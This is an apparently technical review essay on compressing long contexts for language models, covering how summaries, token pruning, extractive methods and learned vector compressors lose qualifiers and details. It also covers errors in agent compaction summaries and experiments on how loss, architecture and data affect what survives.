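A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested this on 300 quarterly filings and 297 earnings calls from large American companies. Each compressor reduced a document to about 4% of its length, which for the written summaries meant 20 bullet points. Two language models then read either the original or the compressed version and estimated whether the company's shares would fall by more than 5% in the next quarter, rise by more than 5%, or do neither. The table gives the percentage of documents for which the most probable outcome changed:

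| What the decision model read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Summary by GPT-5.4 mini | 31.5 | 24.9 |
| Summary by GPT-5.4 mini, told to keep comparisons and caveats | 21.2 | 22.1 |
| Better of two such summaries, after a check against the source | 19.5 | 19.9 |
| Text pruned by LongLLMLingua | 43.0 | 40.8 |
| Text pruned by LLMLingua | 49.8 | 59.7 |

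In one earnings call, Lockheed Martin's managers said the opportunity from Golden Dome, a missile-defence programme, was fluid and not yet possible to quantify. One summary of the call described munitions and Golden Dome as "the main new upside". A decision model was neutral on the shares when given the full call, but predicted they would rise when given this summary.

Lee and colleagues traced many of the changes to lost qualifiers. They split each document into single facts and separated headline results from facts that help interpret them, such as comparisons, causes and caveats. These interpretive facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. Adding the missing ones back to summaries that had changed a decision restored the original decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the same number of routine or randomly chosen facts. The gap was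 narrower for earnings calls, at 33% against 19% to 27%.

The first summary instruction probably caused part of the problem. It required exactly one fact or figure per bullet, with no combining of facts, which separated results from their qualifiers. The better instruction called for each number together with the comparison that gives it meaning. It also specified that another model would use the bullets to make an investment decision, which is information an ordinary summarizer wouldn't have.

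A changed decision isn't necessarily a worse one, since the decision based on the original could be wrong. The study also had models make the decisions instead of human analysts. But the choice of summarizer clearly affected those decisions. Each pair of the four summarizers led to the same decision on only about 75% of the documents on average.

### Is copying safer?

The argument for extraction is that copying can't add a name, number or claim absent from the source. Extracting whole sentences also keeps small words like "not", which token pruning can delete. Tungsununtham and colleagues rely on this argument, and their reward for EffComp has no term for faithfulness, only for whether the reader model answers correctly and how short the text is.

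Copied sentences can still mislead when their context is missing. Suppose the clinic note also contained "She reported dizziness in April. It came from an ear infection." An extract might read "The clinic cut Mrs Okafor's dose from 40 mg to 15 mg on 3 May. She reported dizziness in April." Both sentences are in the source, but together they suggest that dizziness caused the cut. A written summary could prevent this by briefly stating that the cut was due to a tablet shortage, not side effects.

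EffComp's own output in the Ben Stein example begins "He is most well-known on screen as the economics teacher" and omits the sentence that names him. The reader model still answered correctly, but it might not have if the extract had mentioned two men. The pruned financial texts are a more extreme case, because LLMLingua adds no words but changed more decisions than any summary. However, its output at 4% of the original length is mostly fragments, and Lee and colleagues didn't test extracts of whole sentences.

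A selector also has to recognize sentences that matter only in combination. HotpotQA marks the sentences needed to answer each question. When Tungsununtham and colleagues trained EffComp only to keep sentences that contain the answer, it kept 75.8% of the marked sentences. Adding the reward for correct answers raised this to 91.1%.

Gu and colleagues call BRIEF-Pro abstractive, meaning that it rewrites the source, but its training summaries are trimmed source passages, so it learns mostly to copy continuous text. They object that pruners such as LLMLingua may drop crucial details to meet a budget. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama as the reader, BRIEF-Pro scored about nine points higher on average than EXIT, which judges each sentence's relevance and keeps the best ones. Keeping passages continuous may explain some of that lead, but the two methods were also trained differently, and answer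 scores don't measure whether the source supports the compressed text.

In *From Context to EDUs*, Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2025) try to keep related statements together while still copying the original wording. They divide a document into elementary discourse units, the smallest pieces of text that each convey one piece of information, and number them. A language model then outlines the document as a tree of headings, giving a range of unit numbers for each heading instead of rewriting the text. For the clinic note, the outline might be "Dose change, 1–3" and "Parking, 4". A small ranking model scores each part of the outline for relevance to the question, and a program copies the text of the highest-scoring parts, in their original order, until it reaches the length limit. For a question about the dose, the program would copy the first three sentences together, including the denial and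 the shortage.

Only the headings are newly written, and the program doesn't copy them into the compressed text. A wrong heading can still lead the ranking model to skip a passage that the reader needs. Zhou and colleagues' model recovered the main structure with 49.6% accuracy on 248 human-annotated documents, compared with 43.2% for Claude 4 Sonnet, the best general model they tried. It still made mistakes in about half the documents. They also report better answers on tasks such as HotpotQA, but those results, like Gu and colleagues' scores, don't measure how often a selected passage misleads.

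### When a summary becomes the source

Because each compaction summary draws on the previous one, an error can grow in small steps. The first summary of the clinic note might read "The lower dose is probably temporary." The second might shorten this to "temporary dose reduction", and the third might list "return Mrs Okafor to 40 mg" as a pending task. A reader would have to check the original note to find that nobody had planned the return to 40 mg.

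Min and Chen studied 667 summaries produced with OpenClaw's instruction on AppWorld tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as both agent and summarizer. A judge model found no support for 17.9% of the summaries' 26,881 entries. The unsupported share was 3.4% for exact identifiers, 21.0% for decisions and 67.7% for remaining work. Summaries contain so much unsupported planning partly because their instructions call for it. Of the 29 compaction instructions that Min and Chen collected from agent systems, 21 call for decisions or next steps, which tool outputs seldom contain.

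The highest rate, 86.1% for pending user requests, is misleading. OpenClaw automatically puts the task at the top of that list, and Min and Chen didn't count the task instruction as a source because it stays in the agent's context anyway. So many of these entries may be accurate copies of the user's request.

The share of unsupported entries fell from 29.2% in the first summary of a run to 12.6% in the third and later ones. However, an entry counted as supported if it appeared in the previous summary, so an invention in the first summary could count as supported in the second. The drop therefore doesn't mean that later summaries were more faithful.

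However, new errors were a bigger problem than inherited ones. Each summary had about four unsupported decisions and plans, but only 20.5% of them reappeared in the next summary and 5.3% were still there three summaries later, so the summarizer must have been writing new ones every time. Supported decisions and plans disappeared almost as quickly, with 22.6% surviving one summary and 10.1% surviving three. Min and Chen matched entries by their wording, so these figures miss any that survived in different words.

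Researchers examined 35 failed runs to find out whether invented or distorted summary entries do harm. In 29 of them, the agent caused the failure by acting on an entry in the summary. The apps' output did not support 22 of these entries and contradicted another three. In one task, a user wanted to reply to a friend's request for film titles. The summary recorded the next step as sending the whole list, so the agent also sent titles the friend hadn't asked for.

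These numbers cover only failed runs, and unsupported entries were common in successful runs too. Nine of the 35 failures came from variants of a single task. When Min and Chen counted each combination of task and failure pattern once, 15 of the 19 combinations involved a summary entry.

### Checking each entry against its source

Min and Chen's Source-Judged Compaction deletes unsupported entries from a summary before the agent sees it. A search program retrieves passages from the history that share words with each entry. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, then estimates the probability that the entry contains information from the apps' output or the previous summary. The method removes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. It repeats this at every compaction, so the previous summary has already been checked the same way.

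They tested it on 168 AppWorld tasks and on 95 tasks from OfficeBench, which involve documents, spreadsheets and email. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent completed in all three runs:

| What the agent works from | AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 78.6 | 73.8 | 75.8 | 72.6 |
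| OpenClaw summary | 64.3 | 55.4 | 68.4 | 74.7 |
| Summary checked by Jev | 73.2 | 62.5 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Summary checked by the agent's own model | 75.6 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70.5 |

Checking with Jev helped in every column, though the smallest gain was two tasks. However, average success over the three runs rose by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three columns and fell by 1.0 in the last. Using the agent's own model as the judge was worse than no checking in three of the four columns. When Min and Chen repeated identical requests, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its verdict on 8.6% of entries and Jev on 2.1%.

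One AppWorld task shows how removing entries from the summary helps. The user wanted a copy of the previous day's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out, and in two of three runs the agent deleted the meditation line instead of changing its answer to "no". After the check removed that entry from the summary, the agent went back to the user's own words and succeeded in every run.

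That works only because the instruction is still in the context. In a long conversation where earlier requests exist only in the summary, deleting an unsupported reading of a request could remove the only remaining record of that request. Even when the instruction remains, the check sometimes deletes useful entries. In one case it removed a correct note about who should receive a message, and MiniMax-M3 then failed in two of three runs.

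The test is also lenient, because the judge checks only whether an entry contains some information from a source. "The cut on 3 May was due to side effects" might pass because the date is real, even though the source says it was not due to side effects. To catch that error, the judge would have to check whether the source supports the whole statement.

### Keeping a record of commitments

Trukhina and Vashkelis suggest deciding what a summary must preserve before writing it. They define a commitment as anything that could change whether a later response is correct, including requirements, decisions, rejected options and limits. Their framework, Context Codec, stores each commitment as a record with a subject, a value, a scope and a pointer to the supporting text. For the clinic note, one record might have the cause of the dose cut as its subject, with "side effects" given the value "false"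 and the second sentence cited as evidence.

A program writes the compressed text from these records. To verify it, a decoder turns the compressed text back into records, which the system compares with the originals. If an important record is missing, or if the system was unsure about it in the first place, it includes the original wording. The main score is the share of required commitments that the decoder recovers:

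$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A_c \cap A(z)|}{|A_c|}$$

where $A_c$ is the set of required commitments and $A(z)$ the set recovered from the compressed text $z$. Suppose the clinic note has four: the new dose, its date, the denial of side effects and the shortage. "Mrs Okafor has been on 15 mg since the tablets ran out" preserves two of them, so its recall is 0.5. Recall does not fall if a summary adds a false commitment, which takes a separate measure of precision to detect.

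The evidence for the framework is very limited. Trukhina and Vashkelis chose five short examples, marked 12 to 15 commitments in each, and wrote and scored the compressed versions themselves. Ordinary prose summaries kept 61% of the commitments on average and were 68% shorter than the originals. Their compact notation and carefully structured prose both kept all the commitments and were 22% and 24% shorter, respectively, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the notation for its compression. The ordinary summaries had less than half as many tokens as either of these versions, which may explain much of what they lost.

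They acknowledge these limits and describe a fairer test, in which a decoder that has never seen the original reconstructs the records, but they did not run it. Even that test would depend on the list of commitments being correct. If the program that extracts the records misses the "not" in the clinic note, the compressed text can match the records perfectly and still wrongly give side effects as the cause.

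## How much depends on the loss and how much on architecture, data and budget

There is plenty of evidence that compression methods differ both in what they keep and in the loss they minimize, but this doesn't show that the loss decides which details survive. The methods also differ in architecture, training text, compression ratio and reader, and any of these could affect what survives. For example, Gisting and ICAE have different losses, but ICAE also compresses much longer passages than the short instructions Gisting compresses.

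### One loss, three ways of forming the vectors

Feldman and Artzi (2025), in *No Mean Feat*, kept the loss fixed and changed how the compressor forms its vectors. They trained every compressor by distillation alone, on the same text and with the same settings, and compared three designs:

- Causal compression tokens are the usual design and work much like ICAE's memory tokens. Each can attend to the text and to earlier compression tokens but not to later ones, so the first vector is the same whether 10 or 100 vectors follow it.
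- Bidirectional compression tokens can also attend to later ones, so the compressor can adjust each vector to the number available.
- Mean pooling adds no tokens. The text's own tokens attend in both directions, and the compressor averages the final states of each group of neighbours.

Their test suite, BenchPress, uses six sets of questions about passages that always contain the necessary evidence. These are the average F1 scores for compressors trained at a single ratio:

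| Model | Full text | Causal, 4× | Bidirectional, 4× | Pooling, 4× | Causal, 128× | Bidirectional, 128× | Pooling, 128× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.3 | 67.0 | 69.2 | 71.7 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.4 | 64.9 | 66.7 | 70.4 | 43.1 | 41.6 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.9 | 50.9 | 62.0 | 66.4 | 36.2 | 36.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.4 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 61.2 | 28.9 | 29.7 | 29.9 |
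| Gemma2-2B | 72.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 | 69.3 | 44.5 | 44.7 | 45.0 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 65.8 | 56.3 | 57.9 | 62.8 | 35.4 | 36.4 | 33.3 |

With five of the six models, bidirectional tokens beat causal ones by 1 to 2 points at 4×, and pooling beat causal tokens by 5 to 7, without any change of loss. With Qwen3-1.7B, the gains were 11 points and more than 15, but something probably went wrong in the causal run. It scored barely higher than the same design at 16× (49.8), and a causal compressor trained on all the ratios at once scored 57.7 at 4×.

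The compression ratio had a much larger effect. Raising it from 4× to 128× lowered the pooling scores by 24 to 31 points and left little difference between the three designs.

Feldman and Artzi conclude that bidirectional attention is critical, but their comparison for pooling changes both the attention and the way the compressor forms its vectors, so it doesn't establish this. Li and colleagues tested attention separately when they designed their Latent Context Language Models. They trained each variant from scratch on 38 billion tokens, with continuation loss and 16× compression, and causal attention in the encoder gave the lower loss. It also did better when they scaled up the system. In both studies, pooling worked at least as well as added tokens. The different conclusions about attention could come from the different losses, from training from scratch instead of adapting a finished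 model, or from the amount of training. The best architecture may therefore depend on the loss, which would make it impossible to attribute a fixed share of the performance to each.

### The text and the reader

The text a model saw before it became a compressor or reader also matters. The researchers behind *Data Distribution Matters* trained language models from scratch so that they would know exactly what each had seen. One model saw only web pages. For another, five sixths of the text came from scientific papers, code and mathematics. The researchers then paired 500-million-parameter models as compressor and reader and trained the compressor to minimize reconstruction loss at 4×, with the reader frozen. The table shows BLEU scores for the restored text:

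| Compressor's earlier training | Reader's earlier training | Restoring web pages | Restoring the technical mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Web | 42.1 | – |
| Web | Technical | 27.0 | 9.7 |
| Technical | Web | 34.7 | 13.4 |
| Technical | Technical | – | 14.2 |

With the same loss, compression ratio and model size, changing only the reader's earlier training lowered BLEU on web pages from 42.1 to 27.0. The paper concludes that it matters more for the reader to match the text than for the compressor to match it. The web page results support this, but on the technical mix, the pair with a matching compressor scored higher than the pair with a matching reader.

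To explain these results, the paper splits the lowest possible reconstruction loss into the entropy of the text and a mismatch between the text and what the reader can produce:

$$\min L = H(X) + \min_q D(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of texts and $q$ is a distribution the reader can produce from some memory. The formula as printed omits the information that the memory carries about the text. It therefore implies that the loss can never fall below the entropy of the text, which would be true if the reader had the same memory for every text. But the memory changes with the text, and ICAE's reconstruction loss fell far below the entropy of ordinary text. By the earlier derivation for ICAE, the loss equals the entropy of the text, minus the mutual information between text and memory, plus the reader's mismatch. The entropy depends on the choice of text.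 The size of the memory and the design of the compressor limit the mutual information, and the mismatch depends on how well the reader interprets the vectors. All three can vary under the same training objective.

Two memories with equal reconstruction loss can also hold different amounts of information. Suppose notes like Mrs Okafor's average 129 bits. One compressor stores 100 bits and misses 29, and mismatch with the reader adds 10, for a loss of 39. Another stores 120 and misses only 9, but mismatch adds 30, so its loss is also 39. The second memory holds 20 more bits of the note, which a different reader might recover.

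### Where the compressor loses information

*Fix the Structural Bottleneck* tries to measure what the vectors hold, regardless of which model they were made for. The researchers trained three compressors the same way at 4× compression, first on continuation loss and then on questions with known answers. They then froze the compressors and trained a new 158-million-parameter decoder for each to restore the text from its vectors. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama as the base model, the decoder's loss was 4.29 nats per token for ICAE, 4.18 for 500xCompressor and 0.64 for the paper's own method, ComprExIT.

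None of the three was trained on reconstruction, yet ComprExIT's vectors preserved most of the text. Evidently, a detail that the loss doesn't reward can survive if the architecture passes it on and the memory has room. The loss rewards keeping some details but doesn't necessarily penalize keeping the others. Part of the gap may reflect how easy the vectors are to decode. Each ComprExIT vector starts from a group of neighbouring tokens, in order, which should make it easier for a small decoder to restore the text.

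ComprExIT differs from the usual design in two ways. One concerns depth. Most soft compressors output the states of the last layer, which in an ordinary language model serve to predict the next token. ComprExIT instead combines states from every layer of a frozen model. The researchers tested the effect of this by restricting it to one layer at a time, with a 16-layer Llama of 1 billion parameters:

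| Layers that supply the compressor | Average F1 on six question sets |
|---|---|
| Word embeddings only | 44.5 |
| Layer 5 | 61.4 |
| Layer 9 | 63.9 |
| Layer 14 | 60.7 |
| Last layer | 49.4 |
| All layers | 66.6 |

Changing the source from the last layer to layer 9 raised the score by more than 14 points, again with the same loss function. The effect may be smaller in compressors such as ICAE, which adapt the model's weights and so can learn to carry more detail to the last layer.

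The other difference is how the text is divided among the vectors. In ICAE each memory token attends to the text independently, and the researchers found that many attended to the same places. ComprExIT assigns the text to its vectors jointly, giving each an equal total share. Replacing this with ordinary attention over a local window lowered F1 from 66.6 to 61.9.

The comparisons with older methods are less reliable than these ablations. 500xCompressor scored 64.5 with the 3-billion-parameter Llama but only 17.5 with the 1-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues, who developed SAC, got 53.2 with 500xCompressor's design and the same 1-billion-parameter model, at a slightly higher compression ratio. The training and test questions may have differed, but a gap of 36 points suggests that the lower score comes from a failed training run rather than a limit of the architecture.

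### Pruning, vectors and images on the same code tasks

Comparing whole families of methods on one benchmark looks like a direct test, but it changes nearly everything at once. Feng and colleagues gave models the surrounding files of a code repository and asked them to complete a piece of code or to write a function from its description. They tested three pruners (LLMLingua, LongLLMLingua and LLMLingua-2) and four vector designs. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model as the reader and a ratio of about 4×, the BLEU scores were:

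| Repository context | Completion, Python | Completion, Java | New function, Python | New function, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 29.0 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| Full | 32.2 | 32.6 | 10.5 | 17.9 |
| Pruned | 29.7–30.3 | 28.1–31.2 | 6.9–7.5 | 9.7–10.6 |
| Vectors | 37.2–41.3 | 28.9–35.1 | 12.2–13.6 | 13.3–17.2 |

Vectors beat pruning by a wide margin except on Java completion, and Feng and colleagues suggest that the vectors filter out boilerplate. But only the vector compressors had been trained on the benchmark, using more than 10,000 examples. Their scores also hardly changed with the compression ratio. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the best design on Python completion scored between 62.5 and 63.9 on edit similarity, a measure of how closely two strings match, at every ratio from 4× to 128×. If the vectors helped mainly by storing the repository, having 32 times fewer of them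 should have lowered the score. They may act largely as a learned prompt for the task. Giving the reader model vectors from the wrong repository would test this, because they would work almost as well if they were acting as a learned prompt.

The four vector designs provide a fairer comparison because they share a training procedure. They differ in how the compressor extracts each segment's memory and in whether that memory includes the previous segment's. With the 7-billion-parameter model, compressing each segment separately worked better on Python completion, but carrying memory forward worked better on Java. Each language had only 100 test examples, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

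The study also turned code into images for a model that accepts them. At 4× compression, the images nearly matched the full text on Python completion (24.1 against 24.9) but scored about half as high on writing new functions (4.5 against 9.2). The images required a different model, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

One result does seem to reflect what a pruner scores as important. With the smaller reader, all three pruners did worse than no repository context on Python completion, but better on Java. Feng and colleagues point out that Python's indentation is easy to predict but determines the program's structure, so a pruner that scores tokens by surprisal is likely to delete it. That can't be the whole explanation, because LLMLingua-2 doesn't use surprisal and did no better.

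### Changing the loss and little else

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) comes much closer to testing the loss alone. An encoder turns each 256-token chunk into one vector, and a decoder uses the vectors of earlier chunks in place of their text. Badger trained this model either on next-token prediction or on an equal sum of next-token prediction and copying. Each version then had to copy 512 tokens, with the correct earlier tokens of the copy visible at each step. The version trained only on prediction got 43.7% of the tokens right, about what it would get by predicting them without a memory, while the version trained on both got 86.1%. Adding copying to the training lowered accuracy on ordinary prediction only from 43.2% to 42.1%.

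To check whether the first model failed only because copying was new to it, Badger froze encoders trained on prediction and taught the decoder to copy. This helped very little, so the vectors seem to have lacked the information, at least in a form the decoder could learn to use. But the copying task came with its own training sequences, so the two models differed in data as well as loss.

Badger also found a large difference between two architectures trained with the same loss. When trained to restore 512 tokens from one vector, a transformer recovered 43.3% of them, while a masked mixer, which has no attention, recovered 91.8%. The mixer's vector was twice as long, so part of that difference comes from the budget. With 256 tokens, the transformer recovered 95.4% and the mixer 99.6%.

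Other controlled comparisons also show that the loss matters, but the better loss differs between them. Cartridges translated better when trained by distillation than by next-token prediction on the same conversations. In Liu and colleagues' ablation, adding reconstruction lowered SAC's scores at every compression ratio but raised 500xCompressor's at 5×. *REFRAG* (2025), which describes a compressor for retrieved documents, reports that training on reconstruction first was important to the success of later training on continuation. Whether reconstruction helps seems to depend on the compressor and the order of training.

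*Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) crosses three reconstruction settings (none and two variants) with three ways of training the model's behaviour (none, prompt tuning and distillation). When reconstruction had too much weight, the single vector failed to produce the desired behaviour. The tests cover role-play and school mathematics, so they measure whether the model follows a prompt, not which facts survive compression.

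### An experiment that would isolate the loss

A clean test would change only the loss and keep the encoder, frozen reader, documents, number of vectors and starting weights the same in every run. The compressor's size would also have to stay fixed, since *When Less is More* found large differences in fidelity between compressors of different sizes trained with the same loss. Each document would come with the text that follows it, questions with correct answers, and the full-context model's responses, so that the reconstruction, continuation, distillation and answer losses could all use the same material.

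The amount of training is harder to equalize because copying a document might provide 500 target tokens, while a short answer provides five. Researchers could run the comparison once with equal numbers of documents and once with equal numbers of target tokens. They would also need to tune the learning rate for each loss and repeat every run, because results can vary widely between runs with the same loss.

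The tests should then measure each kind of detail separately. For documents like the clinic note, they could ask about:

- a number that appears once, such as the new dose
- a short word that reverses a statement, such as "not"
- which of two numbers is the old dose and which is the new one
- a cause that no single word states
- an irrelevant line, such as the one about parking

Leaving some kinds of question out of training would show what happens to details that the training questions don't cover. Testing a reader with no memory, and one with the memory of a different document, would show how much of the accuracy comes from guessing. Training a new decoder on the frozen vectors would help show whether a detail is missing from them or the original reader fails to use it.

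Researchers would have to repeat all this with at least two architectures and several compression ratios. If compressors trained on continuation lose the parking line with both causal tokens and pooling, and compressors trained on reconstruction keep it with both, that would be good evidence that the loss determines whether the line is kept. If causal tokens lose the line under both losses and pooling keeps it under both, the architecture determines it. If switching from continuation to reconstruction saves the line with only one architecture, the effect of each factor depends on the other.

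Most parts of this experiment already exist, but in separate studies. Liu and colleagues' ablation varies the loss, the compressor and the ratio, but it mostly scores short answers and doesn't separate kinds of detail. Deng and colleagues kept one architecture and found that adding reconstruction at 4× improved exact recall, which is good evidence that a loss can protect a particular kind of detail. BenchPress has a shared training mixture and code for several architectures, but all its compressors are trained by distillation. *When Less is More* has suitable questions about changed facts and relations, but its main runs all use the same mix of reconstruction and continuation. Training the BenchPress compressors with several losses and testing them on questions like those in *When Less is More* would cover most of the experiment.
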